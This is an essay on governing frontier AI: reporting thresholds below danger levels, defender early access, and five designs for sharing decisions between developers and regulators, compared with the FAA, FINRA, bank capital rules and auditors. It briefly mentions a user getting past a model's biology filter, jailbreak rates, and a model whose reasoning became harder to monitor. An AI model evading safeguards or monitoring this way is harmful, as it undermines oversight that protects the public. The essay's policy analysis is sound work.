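Secrecy is easier to justify here than for automated research, because a detailed description of what a model can almost do might guide an attacker. But health planners don't need those details. They could work from a rough date, the likely route of transmission and the number of people who might fall ill, none of which would show anyone how to make a weapon.

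### Reporting below the danger level

A reporting threshold set below the dangerous level is one way to get such warnings. A developer that crosses it has to tell someone but doesn't have to stop.

How far below the threshold developers should start reporting depends on the preparation time. For the earlier hacking threshold of 32-hour tasks, suppose ability doubles every 4.7 months and preparation takes six months. Six months is about 1.3 doublings, which multiplies task length by 2.4, so developers should report a model that can complete tasks of about 13 hours. If ability turned out to double every three months, they should report at eight hours.

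The calculation treats progress as smooth, but capability can jump from one model to the next. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. Challenges solved and hours of work are different units, but if the hours rose by the same factor, a single model could take a developer from below the reporting threshold to above the danger level. Testing during training would catch some of these jumps. A lower reporting threshold would too, but it would also cause more false alarms.

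OpenAI's announcement on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra worked like an informal report of this kind. It gave outsiders 27 days' warning before the release, which was long enough to read about the danger and perhaps for a well-run bank to speed up its software updates, but not for a hospital to replace its old equipment. Anthropic's index could give earlier warning about automated research, since it rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. But nobody has yet said what should happen at 40% or 60%, and people can easily get used to warnings that have no agreed response.

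### Provisional thresholds and published forecasts

A provisional threshold lets work begin before anyone is sure of the right level. In OpenAI's case, defining a cybersecurity threshold early helped much more when the definition came with a description of the work to be done. The company published its High and Critical thresholds at the same time, which makes the comparison fair, but it gave examples of safeguards only for High. It was still working out the Critical safeguards when it already had a model that needed them.

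If a threshold is provisional, the developer can weaken it and call the change a revision. Publishing the reasons for the threshold at the start would make this harder, because critics could ask which reasons had changed.

Forecasts of when AI will cross a threshold are useful even to people who can't influence the threshold. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026, and by its own measurements it did. When it reported this, its date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, was about 18 months away. If officials had started writing a rule then and finished in nine months, they would have left nine months to prepare. A rule that took 24 months would have arrived six months too late.

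But OpenAI's dates are goals, and the company both chooses the definition and judges whether it has met it. It may name an early date to impress investors, or later prefer a distant one to discourage regulation. One success is also little evidence that its next forecast will be right, particularly as the intern was a much easier target. A government could ask several developers and some independent forecasters for a range of dates, using the same definition, and then check their forecasts against what happened. The public would learn whose dates to trust, although not in time for the first threshold.

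### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, has given 150 organisations Claude Mythos Preview. They could start fixing what the model found without having to know where Anthropic or the government would draw a threshold.

This is probably the most useful preparation described here, because it produces repairs as well as warnings. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in a widely used browser, the fix protects even people who have never heard of Glasswing. The June executive order similarly provides for early release to trusted partners.

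The repairs still have to reach the people who need them. Suppose a maintainer takes two weeks to fix a flaw and a hospital takes ten more to install the update, because it has to check that the update won't disrupt its scanners. The hospital then needs the maintainer to have the model at least twelve weeks before attackers have an equally good one. Until the hospital installs the update, the published fix can put it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A rural hospital with one IT technician may take much longer than ten weeks.

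Partners also depend on whoever controls access. In the June shutdown, defenders lost Mythos 5 like everybody else. Some American organisations regained access before anyone knew whether the EU would join, even though European hospitals run much the same software as American ones.

Early access to a model helps defenders more against hacking than against other dangers. A software maintainer who finds a flaw can usually fix it. But a vaccine researcher with early access to a model that had reached CB-2 might learn about a new pathogen years before anyone could make a vaccine for it, and would have to keep that dangerous knowledge secret. With automated research, there may be nothing to share, because the developer would be using the system internally. The only early access that would help outsiders is access to the developer's records.

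## How could developers and regulators share the work?

By mid-July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a plan for sharing these decisions with an outside body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that all three want independent testing of frontier models before public release but disagree about who should make the final decision. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies, and those that comply would gain access to models and markets.

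Another design could be modeled on bank regulation, and two more come from California. The table shows who would make each of the seven decisions under five of these designs. Some entries are interpretations, because the proposals leave gaps.

| Decision | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's federal agency | Public limits, private measurement | Trust but verify | California's verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
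| Which harms count | Standards body | Legislature: four risks | Regulator | Legislature | Not assigned |
| How much risk is tolerable | Standards body, through its pass mark | No "significant" risk of catastrophe; no figure | Regulator | Developer | Developer |
| Which capability stands for the risk | Standards body | Developer | Developer, using some of the regulator's assumptions | Developer | Developer |
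| Which test detects it | Standards body, at first with developers | Developer and an outside evaluator | Developer, with the regulator's approval | Developer | Verifier |
| Which safeguard it calls for | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| What shows that a fix works | Developer and standards body | Agency | Regulator's limit | Developer | Verifier, if anyone hires one |
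| Who may revise the answers | Standards body, perhaps quarterly | Agency, at least yearly | Regulator for the limit, developer for the measurement | Developer, within weeks | State, for the verifiers' qualifications only |

Two cases help to test the designs. In the first, Larch turns out after release to be able to find sequences of small trades that crash a financial market, an ability nobody had tested for. In the second, the student from the earlier example gets past Larch's biology filter.

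### A standards body that the industry pays for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

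The benchmarks would replace compute thresholds for deciding which models the rules cover. The rules would then cover a model that became dangerous with little computation, but only if the benchmarks measured the right ability. A modest model trained on biological data might triple a novice's chance of making a pathogen and still score poorly on general tests. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so nobody would review this one. The body could avoid this by counting a model as frontier-class if it did well on any one dangerous skill.

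Hassabis doesn't specify a passing score for models. The body would therefore also decide how much risk is tolerable, the decision that technical experts have the weakest claim to make. According to TechCentral, independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

The design's main attraction is speed. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about 56% between updates. But the pace of updates might slow once the tests became compulsory. FINRA has to submit most rule changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them for comment, and developers facing a ban would want the same protection.

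FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk brokers "restricted" to warn investors. It didn't use the label in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it isn't disinterested, and these examples don't show how FINRA handles ordinary complaints. Even so, FINRA's failure to use the label that year weakens the case for a similar body for AI companies.

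An AI standards body might depend more on its funders than FINRA does. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, which must join to deal with the public. If six developers funded the AI body equally, each could threaten to withdraw a sixth of its budget. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but Hassabis's scheme begins as voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher quoted by Kahn, wants a clear timetable for making it mandatory.

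The plan has unusually wide support. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and David Sacks, who had accused Amodei's plan of regulatory capture, preferred this one to direct government regulation. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026, but the White House Accord, which Google signed in September, did not create such a body.

If Larch could crash markets, the standards body could add a test for that ability within about three months. The test would apply to the next model, but Larch would already be on sale. Hassabis proposes that developers work with the body on "critical post-release vulnerabilities", but he doesn't mention a power to withdraw a model.

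The failed filter fits that arrangement better. TechCentral suggests that under Hassabis's plan, the flaw in Fable 5 would have led to a managed repair instead of a sudden shutdown. But the government would keep its export-control powers, so it could still shut a model down if it disliked the repair.

### A federal agency that can block a release

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic used to ask only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. He argues that a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules.

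Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

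The agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also offers legislators several ways to limit this power. Under one option, the agency could act only if it found one of these violations:

- the required reports or evaluations were missing;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
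- the developer or the evaluator had concluded that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

That option would prevent the agency from banning a model on a hunch, as Anthropic believes the government did with Fable 5. It would also leave most of the judgement to the evaluator instead of the agency. If government biologists thought Larch was dangerous but the developer and evaluator did not, the agency could challenge the evaluator's credentials but not its conclusion. The agency could block a model even though it had not defined a capability threshold.

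#### How quickly the agency could change its mind

The agency would review which developers the rules cover at least once a year, and it might have wider authority to make rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of a rival plan from OpenAI, points out that an American regulator has to give notice, invite comments and justify each change to binding requirements. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and by June 2026 officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. An evaluator can change its view much faster, so in practice the six-monthly reviews might update the meaning of "significant risk" long before anyone amended the rule.

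OpenAI's plan would require a government evaluation before release but wouldn't let the evaluator block the model. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. Amodei's agency could also be short of staff, but it could legally stop a release.

#### What happened with the 737 MAX

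The FAA has that legal power over aircraft, and it still approved a dangerous one. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn the full extent of the change before they certified the aircraft. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

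An AI agency could make the same mistake if a developer kept training Larch after the evaluator had finished. Anthropic's proposal calls for a new public report when a released model is "materially" more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. The developer would be the first to decide whether a change was material. A safer rule would require the developer to tell the evaluator about every change made after the test and let the evaluator decide whether to repeat the test.

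The FAA handled the repair better than the original approval. It grounded the aircraft after several other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing had to make the software compare two sensors, and pilots had to train for the new system. The process was slow and extremely expensive, but airlines and the public could read the conditions for the aircraft's return, which nobody could do for Fable 5.

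Amodei's agency would respond well to the failed filter if the evaluator had concluded that Larch was now too dangerous. But it might have to wait months for the next evaluation or ask a court for an emergency order. The ability to crash markets would be harder to deal with because it isn't one of the four listed dangers. Anthropic expects the list to change over time, but the agency would have no grounds to act until it did.

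### Public limits and private measurement

Koessler and colleagues propose that a regulator set the tolerable risk and a developer work out the capability threshold. Regulators treat large banks in a similar way. A bank must have enough capital, meaning money from its shareholders and retained profits, to absorb losses on its loans. Regulators decide how much protection depositors need, and since the mid-2000s they have let many large banks use their own models to measure the risk of their loans. A bank that finds less risk can hold less capital and usually earn more, so its incentives are much like those of Larch's developer.

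Supervisors later gave different banks identical imaginary portfolios and asked how much capital each bank's model would require. The answers varied considerably, and since the loans were the same, the differences had to come from the models and the choices behind them. In 2017 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors that sets international banking standards, agreed on a floor that keeps a bank's own figure from falling too far below the result of a standard formula.

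Suppose the standard formula requires $100 million for a portfolio and the floor is 70% (both numbers are invented). One bank's model produces $50 million and another's produces $80 million. The first bank must hold $70 million, while the second can use its own figure. The floor removes most of the benefit of using an optimistic model, though the banks' figures can still differ.

A regulator could apply the same idea to Larch. Under the earlier one-in-10,000 limit, the developer got a threshold of ten times a novice's original chance of success by cutting its guess of the number of would-be attackers from fifty to eleven. If the regulator published fifty as the standard figure and set a 70% floor, the developer would have to assume at least 35. Its threshold could then be at most about 3.9 times the novice's original chance. The weakness is that bank regulators had decades of data on unpaid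 loans, while the fifty attackers would still be a guess. If that guess were badly wrong, every developer would be wrong in the same direction.

The imaginary portfolios may be the more useful idea. A regulator could give every developer's testers the same older model and ask them to measure how much it helps novices. If one team reported a twofold improvement and another a fivefold one, the regulator would know that their methods differed, without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

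Tom Wheeler of Brookings, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission quoted in TechCentral, argues that the Basel Committee succeeded because banks and countries that ignored its standards faced penalties. A published minimum standard for AI would need penalties too.

Under this design, the limit would seldom change, while developers could improve their measurements at any time with approval. But regulators can be slow to respond when the measurements go wrong. Bank regulators agreed on the floor more than a decade after they let banks use their own models.

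This design could handle a failed filter particularly well, because the risk limit also sets the standard for repairs. Suppose Larch would add a yearly risk of five in 10,000 without its filter. To meet the limit of one in 10,000, the filter has to remove at least 80% of that risk. If the student's trick reduces this to 60%, the remaining risk is two in 10,000, and a repair must bring the filter back to at least 80%. These percentages are hard to estimate, especially when attackers share what they learn.

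How the regulator words the limit affects whether it covers the unforeseen ability. A limit on catastrophic harm of any kind would cover a market crash, even though nobody had written a capability threshold for causing one, but a limit on deaths from biological attacks wouldn't. Someone would still have to discover what Larch could do before it did any damage.

### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach in 2025, and California's SB 53 put much of it into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, considers how to make it work. Under this approach, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, because they have most of the technical knowledge. Public bodies then check the developers' claims, and legislators use the findings to write better rules.

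Ziosi and her co-writers think early decisions about how to carry out SB 53 will shape California's approach for years. The state has to settle which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They regard the law as a first step and also want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One contributor has since moved to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI, while another contributor now works for the state office that receives incident reports. These moves suggest that few people understand these questions well enough to verify anything, though they aren't evidence of bias.

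Company accounts are a useful comparison. A company keeps its own books and an outside auditor checks them, but an independent board sets the accounting standards, including how profit is defined, so investors can compare one firm with another. Under SB 53, developers also report on themselves, but they have no common standard because each sets its own thresholds.

Auditing failed badly in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding its debts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded by creating a public board to oversee auditors and banning them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. California would need similar safeguards if it wanted the verification in its "trust but verify" approach to be as strong as the trust.

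Developers can revise their thresholds within weeks, but California takes much longer to change its definitions. Its annual review of which models and companies SB 53 covers does not start until 2027, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The review could matter for models such as DeepSeek's, which fall below the compute threshold. American government tests suggest that DeepSeek's models are far easier to jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

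#### California's stronger proposal

Eight days after the Carnegie report, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving the state a much larger role. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent tests throughout training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit how far companies use AI to develop its own successors.

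If the baseline standards included capability thresholds, the companies with identical models in the earlier example would face the same threshold. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin supports the proposal and wants limits on automated research within three to nine months. The recommendations aren't law, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December, but the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

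Trust but verify is a reasonable way to discover abilities that nobody foresaw, because it gathers evidence without requiring legislators to name each danger in advance. It is less good at dealing with those abilities once they are found. Larch's ability to crash markets would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk if a human trader was directing the model. The state might learn of it from a developer's report and still have to wait for a new law before it could act.

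SB 53 doesn't let officials order a repair to the filter either. Newsom's emergency power would let them switch Larch off, but they would also need a published condition for switching it back on. Without one, California could repeat the dispute over Fable 5.

### Independent verifiers, and who pays them

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on checking AI companies' claims. One of them, SB 813, expressly does not require any developer to hire a verifier, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from its sponsor's office, describes a voluntary framework. The CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, makes the laws sound stricter than they are.

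SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI models. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for admitting these organizations and the procedures for suspending or removing them. Applicants must show that their staff are competent and describe the tests they intend to use. The state therefore decides which organizations may assess models, but each organization can choose its own tests and its own standard for passing them.

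AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling an audit of compliance with state law, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that could impair their independence. People can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the register.

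Both deadlines are late given how fast models are improving. At the AI Security Institute's doubling rate, the hacking tasks that models can complete would be about ten times as long by the deadline for SB 813's criteria as when the bill was signed, and about sixty times as long by the deadline for the register. The state must then keep the criteria up to date, and verifiers can change their own tests whenever they need to.

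SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier, provided that the fee is at the normal market rate and doesn't depend on the result. This prevents developers from openly buying a favorable report, but a verifier might still soften its conclusions, without being asked, to avoid losing a client. A verifier with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one disliked a report and went elsewhere. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has raised this conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

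#### The warning from credit ratings

Before the financial crisis, banks paid the credit-rating agencies that graded their mortgage securities, and many poor securities received top grades. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) cites this as a reason not to copy the agencies for AI. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail.

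But Underwriters Laboratories also charges the manufacturers whose products it tests, so who pays can't be the whole explanation. Unlike credit rating agencies, it tests products against published safety standards, and its mistakes come to light sooner. A badly wired toaster may catch fire within weeks, while a bad mortgage security can look sound for years. A verifier's mistake about a biological filter might stay hidden until an attack, which makes AI verification more like credit rating in the respect that matters most.

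Anthropic's framework has some of the better ideas for reducing the conflict of interest. Developers could pay into a common fund, and officials could rate evaluators on the quality of their reasoning, then assign highly rated ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. Evaluators who knew they might be assigned to any developer next would have less reason to please the current one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using research centres that the US government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the federal tests for hacking ability. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal also addresses a fault in the June executive order, which lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold and decide whether a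 model meets it, leaving nobody outside the agency in a position to catch a mistake. Using the research centres would add time and expense, and government agencies would still make the final decision.

Independent verifiers might find Larch's ability to crash markets sooner than a single agency would, because each could explore something different. If one found it, SB 813 wouldn't oblige the developer to do anything. The developer could also hire a verifier to attack its patch for the failed filter, and a good report might help it in court. Under SB 813, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't decide the case. A developer that expected a bad report could choose not to ask for one.

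### Beginning with principles and tightening them

All five designs need definitions, and nobody can write good ones for every danger at once. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and others suggested that legislators first require developers to follow broad safety principles, with a regulator closely watching how they do so. The requirements would become more specific as people learned which practices worked. The regulator would have to build up its staff from the start, because it takes expertise to tell whether a company is following a principle or only claiming to.

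For Larch, the first version might require the developer to prevent novices from getting substantial help with biological weapons. After comparing developers' trials for a year, the regulator could publish guidance on how to run them. Later it could write a rule that set the threshold at threefold and required outside testers to spend two hundred hours attacking a repaired filter before it returned to use.

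Hassabis and Amodei would also tighten their schemes in stages, but the later stages may never come, or may come in the wrong order. Khan criticises the order in OpenAI's plan, which would replace state laws with federal ones that depend on tests nobody has developed yet. If Congress overrode the state laws first, developers could spend years under neither system.

The faster the regulator can write the specific rule, the longer it can watch how the principle works in practice. In the earlier example of a hacking threshold, a regulator that needed two months to write the rule could watch for about six months first, but one that needed nine months would have no time to watch.

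The principle should probably stay in force after the rule takes effect, since each covers the other's weakness. A principle against enabling catastrophes would apply to Larch's effect on financial markets as soon as someone discovered it, whereas a rule about biology wouldn't. The rule would be more useful when the filter failed, because the developer and the regulator would know how many hours of testing the repair had to withstand.

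### A list of judgements that developers must disclose

A regulator can also make developers' choices easier to challenge without making the choices itself. Martino Lena proposes that the next version of the EU's code of practice include a public list of the judgements developers have to make that science can't settle. Developers would have to explain each decision, but the AI Office wouldn't tell them what to decide. She thinks it is too optimistic to aim for fixed safety standards while the technology is changing so quickly.

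One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its written reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's good behavior and said it would not accept a further loss of monitoring. Better experiments might show exactly how much monitoring had been lost, but not how much loss is acceptable. A reader could easily miss that distinction in a long technical document.

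For Larch, such a list might include these questions:

- How many people did you assume want to mount an attack, and why?
- What did you compare the model with?
- How did you count questions that it refused to answer?
- Which abilities did you decide not to test for?
- When did you stop attacking the safeguards?

The regulator could then compare the answers. If four developers assumed about fifty attackers and a fifth assumed eleven, it could start by asking about the difference. Martino Lena notes that the office could begin compiling the list from documents that developers have already published, and add a question as soon as it learned of a new kind of judgement.

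A list like this would work with any of the designs. Hassabis's standards body could use the answers to improve its tests, and Amodei's agency could give them to the evaluators. A California verifier could refuse to sign a report that left out an answer.

The list would help a little with Larch's effect on markets. If every developer answered that it hadn't tested for financial harm, the regulator would at least see the gap before someone exploited it. Once the student had got past the filter, the regulator could tell from the last answer whether the developer had stopped looking after two hundred hours or twenty. Developers could still give vague or identical answers, so the regulator would need the power to send an answer back.
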